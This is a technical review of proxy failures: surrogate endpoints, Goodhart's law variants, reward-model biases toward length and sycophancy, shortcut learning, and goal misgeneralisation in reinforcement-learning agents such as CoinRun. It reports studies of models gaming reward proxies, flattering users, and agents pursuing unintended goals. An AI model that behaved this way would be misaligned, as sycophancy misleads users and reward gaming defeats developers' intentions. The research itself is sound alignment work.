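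A treatment may harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on cancer trials, explains that the consequences depend on how the harm varies. Suppose that drugs shrink tumours by different amounts, and that each unit of shrinkage prevents two deaths per hundred patients. If side effects kill one patient in a hundred on every drug, the drugs that shrink tumours most still save the most lives. If side effects kill two more patients in a hundred for each unit of shrinkage, no drug saves lives overall. If they kill three more per unit, the drugs that shrink tumours most do the most harm.

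In VanderWeele's analysis, a common cause can also produce the correlation between surrogate and outcome. For instance, damaged heart muscle might cause both extra beats and deaths. Suppressing the beats would then leave the risk of death unchanged. A strong enough correlation from the common cause can even hide that improving the surrogate is itself harmful.

A common cause also makes Prentice's condition hard to check. Suppose a drug does nothing except suppress extra heartbeats. If a patient on the drug has as many extra beats as a patient on placebo, the treated patient would have had more without the drug, and so probably has the more damaged heart and is more likely to die. In the graph treatment → beats ← damage → death, the number of beats is a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path between treatment and death. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate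 endpoints in drug development process* credits Pearl with the general point that comparing patients with the same surrogate value is not equivalent to controlling that value by experiment. The bias can also cancel a real direct effect of the treatment, so a surrogate may pass the check by accident.

The remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the same people for whom the surrogate matters. In the invented example below, survival depends only on the level of the surrogate.

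| Surrogate level | Patients at this level who survive | Untreated patients at this level | Treated patients at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Medium (1) | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| High (2) | 92% | 10% | 60% |

The treatment raises the average level from 1.0 to 1.4, but survival falls from 86.2% to 83.2%. This happens because half the patients rise from medium to high, which hardly affects their survival, while a tenth drop from medium to low, which is very dangerous.

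This example meets Prentice's condition exactly, because the treatment affects survival only through the surrogate. The condition guarantees that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on survival, but it does not guarantee that a treatment that raises the average surrogate level improves survival. An investigator who knew the surrogate's whole distribution and the survival rate at each level could have predicted the harm.

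Answering "probably not" to all three questions gives more reason to trust the surrogate, though the answers depend on medical judgement. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* instead stresses evidence from past trials on whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on survival. This evidence tests the inference directly, but a new drug with a new side effect may still not fit the pattern.

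### Four ways in which selection fails

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use the name *Goodhart's law* for several different effects. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

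**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in AI, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players.

Suppose that a test score M is the sum of an applicant's true ability G and an independent error N, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected ability of someone who scores m is

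E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N))

so a score of 3 implies an expected ability of 1.5. Ability and error have the same distribution here, so on average each contributes half of any score.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact proxy. It is fairly harmless in this example, because an applicant who scores 3 is still a better choice than one who scores 2, whose expected ability is 1. The employer will only be disappointed by the size of the benefit. *Embedded Agency* calls this form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction can change the choice when some scores are more accurate than others. If another applicant scores 2 on a test whose error has a variance of only 0.25, their expected ability is 2/1.25 = 1.6, slightly more than the 1.5 expected of the person who scored 3 on the noisier test.

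Rare large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the test is exact for 99% of people, but a fault adds ten points to one person in 200 and subtracts ten from another one in 200. The error still has mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 3 implies an expected ability of almost exactly 3, because the fault would produce that score only for someone with an ability of −7 or 13, and such people are far rarer. But a score of 10 implies an expected ability of about 0, because an average person with ten extra points is far more likely than a person with an ability of 10.

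El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of strong optimisation depends on how often very large discrepancies between goal and measure occur (the tail of the discrepancy distribution). They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

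**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection moves into a range where the old relation no longer holds. Sometimes the learned relation was only an approximation, like the straight line that fitted X² well between 0 and 1 and failed at 3. In other cases the relation itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that under-report wind speeds above their design limit. Anyone who learned in moderate winds how much damage to expect from each reading would underestimate the damage from a storm.

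**Causal Goodhart** occurs when an intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure of learning without increasing learning. Manheim and Garrabrant's other example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Many windmills in one area slow the wind, so even a perfectly accurate model becomes wrong. The arrhythmia drugs are also an example of causal Goodhart.

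**Adversarial Goodhart** involves people or other agents with goals of their own. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The loan applicants who put on Oxford shoes were also manipulating a proxy for their own benefit.

The four forms need different remedies. A statistician can correct a regressional error from existing data if the size of the noise is known. Correcting an extremal error requires observations from the new range, and correcting a causal one requires an experiment or a causal model. In the adversarial case, even a good experiment's results can become outdated, because people change their behaviour once they learn how the proxy works.

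*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a principled limit on optimising general-purpose AI, because developers can never specify their intentions perfectly and cannot find out in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful. These premises support caution, but being unable to rule out a harmful discrepancy between the specified and intended goals does not show that one is likely. A developer who can still check the true goal on some outputs may notice when performance on it starts to decline. Such checks are less useful if the failure is sudden and irreversible, as Maier and colleagues fear.

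### Reward models and answer length

A *reward model* is a proxy for human preferences that developers fit as a predictor and then optimise. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, together with a record of which answer a person or another judge preferred. They then train a network to give each answer a number r, its reward, such that

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

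If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, while an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has a probability of about 88%. Next, the developers train a language model to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. This training changes the answers that the reward model has to score. Apart from any errors in the reward model, an agent can learn a proxy goal even when the reward is correct, so a correct reward would not guarantee a good result.

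*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to favour length. Optimising the reward then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, adversarial effects were not expected from the models of the time, but its results might not extend to more capable ones.

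In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of length in three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers, Stack votes on technical answers, and RLCD dialogues with automatically generated preferences. The correlations in the table are calculated across eight answers to the same question. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

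| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward model picks the preferred answer | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after optimisation | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Length only weakly predicted the recorded preferences, but it correlated strongly with reward. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after optimisation within each band. On WebGPT, rewards barely improved among answers of similar length.

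Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a chosen length, which was longer than the original average. On WebGPT, judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the ordinary reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length rule and 63% for the ordinary reward model. Selecting longer answers from the original model had less effect. When the researchers took eight of its answers and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model made the optimised model write more descriptively instead of just padding its answers. The effect of raising the proxy therefore depended on the method, as it does when test scores are raised by teaching or by leaking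 answer sheets. The judges were language models and may have favoured length, so all these percentages are uncertain.

The simplest remedy is to balance the data so that the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing discards examples, which may account for some of the loss. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed and was still 0.62. The best result was on Stack, where optimising against the model trained on balanced data gave answers averaging 148 tokens. Judges preferred these to the ordinary optimised answers 57% of the time.

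### Causal and counterfactual training data

Removing every correlation between reward and length would be a mistake, because a more informative answer often needs more words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this point and cites evidence that an uncorrected model's reward rises little beyond about 100 tokens. Researchers want a reward model that ignores padding but still rewards useful content.

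Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to achieve this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* with Crome, a method that uses two kinds of artificial training pairs. For the first, a language model lists attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Since neither answer addresses the question, the reward model should learn to give no credit for differences in length or style.

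With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that judges answers in pairs, accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, and 87.8% with Crome. On the safety questions, Crome scored 87.1% and the earlier method scored 74.7%. With a Qwen2.5 model, however, Crome scored lower than the earlier method on the difficult chat questions (61.7% compared with 64.8%).

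The researchers then changed the test examples in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the original examples, compared with 21.5% for the earlier method, so most of the sensitivity to these changes remained.

A reward model that predicts preferences accurately on a benchmark may still fail when its score is optimised. Srivastava and colleagues tested mild optimisation by using each reward model to select the best of 32 answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9%, and called the rest ties. This is encouraging, but selecting from 32 answers optimises the proxy much less than training a language model to maximise it.

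The theoretical argument for Crome assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that quality does not affect the incidental attributes. Length violates the second assumption whenever adding relevant facts makes an answer longer. The tied pairs are meant to deal with such cases. Crome also relies on a language model to identify the attributes that make an answer good, and assumes that these attributes are causal.

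Other methods address the same problem. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a training term that pushes the reward to stay the same when an irrelevant attribute changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the network's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts, and reports that this made rewards for mathematical answers much less sensitive to length. *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface cues with fixed rules instead of asking a language model to rewrite the answer. Examples with no valid rewrite under these rules keep their original weight in training.

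*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses contrasting examples to reduce five biases in reward models: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). The method brought the models closer to human preferences without much loss of general accuracy. But the tests covered only single English questions, and sycophancy may develop over a longer conversation.

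Fixing one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that optimisation may shift to whatever bias remains. It cites research in which a language model optimised to exploit either length or sycophancy also showed more of the other. A developer who measures only length could therefore mistake a shift to another bias for an improvement.

Sycophancy has been especially hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each had ranked the correct answer first when the user expressed no opinion. All five showed significant sycophancy once the user suggested an answer, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest. Simple linear corrections did not work well, because the bias and the reward shared a direction in the network's internal activity.

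*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the reward depend on scores for named behaviours, each with a weight that developers can inspect. In one model, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the written principles behind the training preferences explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Penalising sycophancy made the rewards less sensitive to the user's opinion, including on arguments, a type of text left out of training. Some sensitivity remained even under strong penalties, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise. If the grader gives the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score, a larger penalty makes that answer more likely to get the higher reward.

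## Shortcut learning

A reward model that favours long answers may do well on its usual test data because people often prefer the longer answer there. Such a rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that passes the usual tests but fails under shifts the designer cares about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts by their place in nested sets of decision rules. Its example is a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

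| Set of rules | What the rules get right | A rule that gets this far but no further |
|---|---|---|
| All decision rules | Nothing in particular | Answer "star" if any pixel is white |
| Training solutions | The training pictures | Memorise the training pictures |
| Solutions to the usual test | New pictures from the same distribution too | Go by the location |
| Intended solution | Pictures under the relevant shifts too | None: going by the shape passes every test |

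Each set lies inside the one above it, and shortcuts are the rules in the third set that are not in the fourth. Counting white pixels is another shortcut, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. It passes the usual test, as the intended rule does, but fails when the sizes of the shapes are random.

The network learned to tell stars from moons by their location and did no better than chance when they appeared elsewhere. It was *fully connected*, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues mention rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

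*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines spurious features in terms of probabilities. A feature is spurious if it adds information about the target beyond what the core features provide in training, but adds none in deployment. A model takes a shortcut if it relies on such a feature. The paper studies models that predict which of two search algorithms will get closer to the minimum of a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values unevenly without changing their order does not affect the algorithms, but it changes many of the measurements that the models use.

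The model's R², the share of variation in the target that it explains, fell from 0.85 on the original functions to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to measurements that stretching does not affect scored 0.45 on both. Anyone who compared the two models only on the original functions, as is usual, would have picked the one that did worse on the stretched functions.

Tanaka and colleagues' definition excludes an important case. If every photograph shows the animal's shape clearly, the shape alone determines the label, so the background adds no information even in training. The background is then not spurious by their definition, but networks still rely on it because of how they are trained.

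### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Networks tend to learn simple features and neglect complicated ones that predict the target just as well, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on artificial data with several predictive features. In one dataset, a single threshold on the simplest feature separated the two classes, while on the other features the classes alternated in five bands. After the researchers scrambled the simplest feature, the models ranked members of one class above members of the other no better than chance. When they scrambled all the other features instead, the models still ranked every member of one class above every member of the other. Three types of network ignored the complicated features completely.

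Saying that a network chose a feature because the feature is simple is circular unless we can measure simplicity independently of that choice. The experiments measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Features in photographs have no such obvious measure. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why earlier researchers used partly artificial images.

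Learning one cue can stop a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Training changes a network's weights mainly in response to examples that the network still gets wrong or is unsure about. Once the network can recognise the cow in a photograph from the grass, the photograph produces hardly any error, so further training on it does little to help the network learn the cow's shape.

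*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0

so that making one feature stronger weakens the response to the other. The paper proves that this happens when one of two features is stronger and the network's learning of them is coupled. The proof applies to a linear approximation of very wide networks with two classes.

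In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift in the points opened a gap just wide enough for a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training and several standard remedies did not help. A penalty on large outputs did help, because it limited how much the network could rely on the horizontal coordinate. Some error therefore remained, and the network could reduce it by learning to use the vertical coordinate.

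Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant cue still holds in deployment, ignoring weaker ones reduces overfitting.

The size of the steps in training (the learning rate) also affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cited evidence that large steps favour simple patterns shared by many examples, which might suggest more shortcuts. But Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that large steps made networks rely less on spurious cues, across several datasets and types of network. They think confident mistakes on conflict cases are an important part of the explanation. This would fit gradient starvation, since a confident mistake produces a large error for the network to learn from.

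### A two-feature classifier

A model may rely on an image's background even when the object's shape always predicts the label and is just as simple a feature. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces this reliance to two imbalances in the training data, called statistical skew and geometric skew.

*Statistical skew* arises because matching examples outnumber conflict cases. Let the shape x₁ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background x₂ be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The background matches the animal in 95% of photographs. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "cow" if it is positive. The loss is e^(−score) for a cow and e^(score) for a camel, so the average loss is

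L = 0.95·e^−(w₁ + w₂) + 0.05·e^−(w₁ − w₂)

where the first term comes from the matching photographs and the second from the conflict cases. Both weights start at zero, and training changes them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

dw₁/dt = 0.95·e^−(w₁ + w₂) + 0.05·e^−(w₁ − w₂)

dw₂/dt = 0.95·e^−(w₁ + w₂) − 0.05·e^−(w₁ − w₂)

At the start, both exponentials are 1, so the shape weight grows at a rate of 1 and the background weight at a rate of 0.9. The classifier therefore gives the background almost as much weight as the shape. As training continues, the loss on the matching photographs shrinks faster than the loss on the conflict cases, until the two terms are nearly equal and the background weight stops growing. But it never decreases. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives the exact solution:

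w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 1.9t)

w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 0.1t)

| Training time t | Shape weight w₁ | Background weight w₂ | w₂ / w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The classifier gets every training photograph right from the first step, because w₁ is always larger than w₂. It can fail when the shape is harder to see. If fog halves the shape signal, a cow on sand scores 0.5 × 1.84 − 1.15 = −0.23 at t = 10, and the classifier labels it a camel. At t = 100 it would classify this cow correctly, but it would still misclassify one whose shape signal had fallen to a third. The ratio in the last column falls only because w₁ keeps growing, and w₁ grows with the logarithm of the training time, so reducing the ratio to 0.05 would take about 14 trillion units of time. If the background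 matched the animal only half the time, w₂ would stay at zero.

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with an added cue that matched the label and one with a cue that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Networks trained on this set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, although the two sets differed only in the number of copies of the matching images.

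*Geometric skew* would remain even if training went on forever. Given enough time, a linear classifier of this kind approaches the *max-margin* solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In the example above, this solution ignores the background. But some real photographs are harder than others, and a large group is likely to contain harder ones than a small group. Suppose that the least clear animal among the matching photographs has a shape signal of only 0.2, while every animal in the few conflict cases has a signal of 1. The weights must then satisfy

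0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

A classifier that used only the shape would need w₁ = 5, so its squared weights would sum to 25. The solution with the smallest sum, about 3.2, has w₁ ≈ 1.67 and w₂ ≈ 0.67. It classifies every training photograph correctly, but it would give an unclear cow on sand a score of 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 ≈ −0.33 and label it a camel, while the shape-only classifier would label it correctly.

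The argument assumes that larger groups need larger weights, which Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed for handwritten digits and small photographs but did not prove in general. They proved that, within a class of simple tasks, linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious cue if both skews are absent. They expect deep networks on real tasks to fail in other ways as well.

### Predicting which cue a language model will follow

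Language models also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a dataset of arguments on which BERT, an early language model, scored above chance by checking for the word "not". More recent experiments have tested which of two cues a model follows when both predict the label perfectly. Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose. They then tested it on English code and Spanish prose, and found that it had learned to distinguish Spanish from English rather than code from prose.

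The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text, including tone, formality and truthfulness. They gave each feature a number, its *feature strength*. The difference between two strengths predicts how strongly the model will favour one cue over the other in conflict cases, much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. A difference of 2 corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 for the stronger cue's answer. When the researchers predicted a pair's result using only the other pairs, they identified the winner correctly 92.4% of the time.

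They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity without changing the model. Strengths predicted the winner for probes 96.5% of the time. But a cue's strength for probes was only weakly related to its strength when the researchers trained the model itself, so strength depends on the training method as well as the cue. It can also depend on how the cues are paired. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to go by mood. When the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, it learned to go by confidence.

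Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features. A developer who trains a lie detector on true statements from one source and false statements from another may therefore get one that detects the source instead. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped when training the model itself but made little difference to the probes.

Feature strength predicts which cue a model will rely on but doesn't explain why. The main experiments used one small model and mostly artificial passages, and the researchers used AI tools for much of the work. They thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, but gave their overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

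### Generative classifiers

If a model fails to learn useful cues because easier ones already predict the label, one remedy is to train it on a task that the easier cues alone cannot solve. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tried this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. A discriminative classifier learns P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image. A *generative classifier* learns P(X | Y), or what the whole image looks like for each label, and then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label y with the largest P(x | y) · P(y). A generative model of cow photographs therefore has to account for the cow as well as the grass.

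Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks. For three of them, accuracy under shift means accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For Camelyon, which contains tissue slides, it means accuracy at a new hospital. For FMoW, which contains satellite images, it means accuracy in a different period on the region where the model does worst. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Usual test, ordinary | Usual test, generative | Under shift, ordinary | Under shift, best other discriminative method | Under shift, generative |
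|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best under shift every time, although its lead on CelebA was only half a point. The paper's title overstates the result, since the classifier's accuracy on Waterbirds was still 17 points lower on the worst group than on the usual test. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch to keep the comparison fair, so it is uncertain whether generative classifiers would keep their advantage over ordinary classifiers pretrained on other images.

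To find out why the generative classifiers did better, Li and colleagues measured how much each example still changed the model as training continued. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the majority examples soon stopped affecting the ordinary classifier, as expected from gradient starvation, but their effect on the generative classifier did not fade. They also tested whether learning to predict text would help by itself. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict the comments as well as the labels, without giving it the label first, and its accuracy on the worst group hardly changed (35.4%, compared with 35.7%).

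In a simulation with a reliable core feature and a spurious one that was right 90% of the time, a simple generative method needed 16 examples to learn to give the spurious feature almost no weight, while the ordinary method needed thousands. But when Li and colleagues made the core feature noisier, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one on both tests. Generative classifiers seem to rely most on whichever feature varies least within a class. This helps when an animal's shape is more consistent than the background, but may hurt when the reverse is true.

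Generative classifiers also need a lot of computation, because they evaluate each input once for every possible label. For images, each evaluation takes many passes through the network, and Li and colleagues say this currently requires an impractical amount of computation.

### Failure without a spurious correlation

A model can also fail under shift because of a feature that never correlated with the target. In *feature contamination*, a network learns an irrelevant feature along with a useful one. For example, a small network could classify photographs of cows and camels using two inputs, shape and lighting. The shape is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The lighting is +1, for warm light, in every training photograph, so it does not help tell the animals apart. The network has two units, a cow unit that adds to the score for "cow" and a camel unit that subtracts from it. Each unit outputs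 a weighted sum of the shape and the lighting if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

Suppose the cow unit starts with a weight of 0.1 on shape, the camel unit starts with −0.1, and both start with zero on lighting. The cow unit is active only for cows. Training on each cow photograph raises the unit's weights on shape and lighting by the same amount, because both inputs are +1. When its shape weight reaches 1.1, its lighting weight is 1. The camel unit likewise ends up with −1.1 on shape and 1 on lighting. In cold light, where the lighting input is −2, the cow unit's sum for a cow is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, so it outputs zero. The camel unit also outputs zero, and the same happens with camels, so the network gives both animals a score of zero.

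This requires units that switch off. In a linear classifier, the cow images would raise the weight on lighting and the camel images would lower it by the same amount, so the weight would stay at zero. Balancing the training data would not help, because the lighting is already the same for both animals.

It is hard to tell from a real failure whether a model has learned a shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of their training photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When all the test photographs were green, a network's accuracy fell by roughly 20%. The researchers traced the drop to a hidden spurious correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. In another experiment, they added a line to one colour channel of every training image and made it brighter in testing. Accuracy fell by roughly 27%, although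 the line had nothing to do with the label. They argue that the network used that channel to recognise objects, so anything added to the channel also affected its answers.

Models can also perform differently across groups without relying on any obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias toward simple examples can harm one group even when the data are balanced, because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

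Failure under shift is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The lighting never helped the contaminated network predict anything, so it is not a shortcut feature. Geirhos and colleagues' scheme would still classify the network as a shortcut, because it passes the usual test and fails under shift. To attribute a failure to a shortcut, we also need evidence that the cue was useful in training. Tanaka and colleagues have such evidence, because the measurements that stretching affects raised R² from 0.45 to 0.85 on the original functions. The drop to 0.23 would not be enough by itself, since it could have had another cause, such as measurements outside the training range.

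The experiment with duplicated images provides stronger evidence. Nagarajan and colleagues changed only how often the cue matched the label, and the networks' reliance on the cue changed too. Contamination cannot explain that difference, because contamination does not depend on a correlation between the cue and the label.

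## Goal misgeneralisation and how it differs from shortcut learning

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Most known examples come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an *agent* acts in an environment, receives a number (the *reward*) after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*.

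The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles and monsters but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

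### Definitions

For Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward after a shift but still acts capably, as if it were maximising some other reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system. It sets three conditions for the new situation:

- The system is capable of achieving the intended goal.
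- Its behaviour does not achieve that goal.
- Its behaviour does achieve some other goal.

Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would get it to do the task well. Langosco and colleagues do not require this condition, and the difference can change whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an agent runs past the coin because it can't recognise coins in the middle of a level, and a little extra training doesn't help. Shah and colleagues would call this a loss of capability.

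A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralisation. If designers reward the wrong thing, the agent's unwanted behaviour earns a high reward. In CoinRun the reward was right, and agents that ran past the coin earned little. One can therefore often tell the two problems apart by checking how much training reward the behaviour earns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen at once, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalises badly from it.

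Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a loss of competence, as Shah and colleagues show with an agent that moves through a three-dimensional world. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode, gaining reward for a correct sphere and losing reward for a wrong one. In training, another bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

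### What the CoinRun agents learned

A small change to the training levels was enough to fix the CoinRun failure. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and 2% was enough to improve the agents' behaviour greatly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the coin's range instead. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level.

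An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it by chance, so both groups compared their results with levels in which the coin was invisible. In the replication, agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than expected from the invisible-coin baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

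"Run to the end of the level" is still ambiguous because the level ends in a wall, so the agent might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which it had learned by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it ran straight through and kept going.

Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, while the actor moved right. Neither had learned to value the coin, and checking the critic would have been misleading about what the agent would do. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could misbehave in this way even if its critic had learned the right values.

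The follow-up *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent behaved correctly when it continued to learn on the test levels without receiving any information about reward there. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which of them the designers wanted, so something in the learning method must have favoured the coin.

### Keys, shields and redundant questions

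In *keys and chests*, another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and spends one key on each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agents took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent got distracted by the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those. The detours reduced the agents' total discounted reward because later rewards count for less. For example, if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a 50-step detour reduces the value of the last chest by about 40%.

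Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid world where the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Picking up a shield earns no points, but each shield destroys one monster. Monsters are nearly always around during the first 25 steps, so shields are useful then. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, switched to apples as intended.

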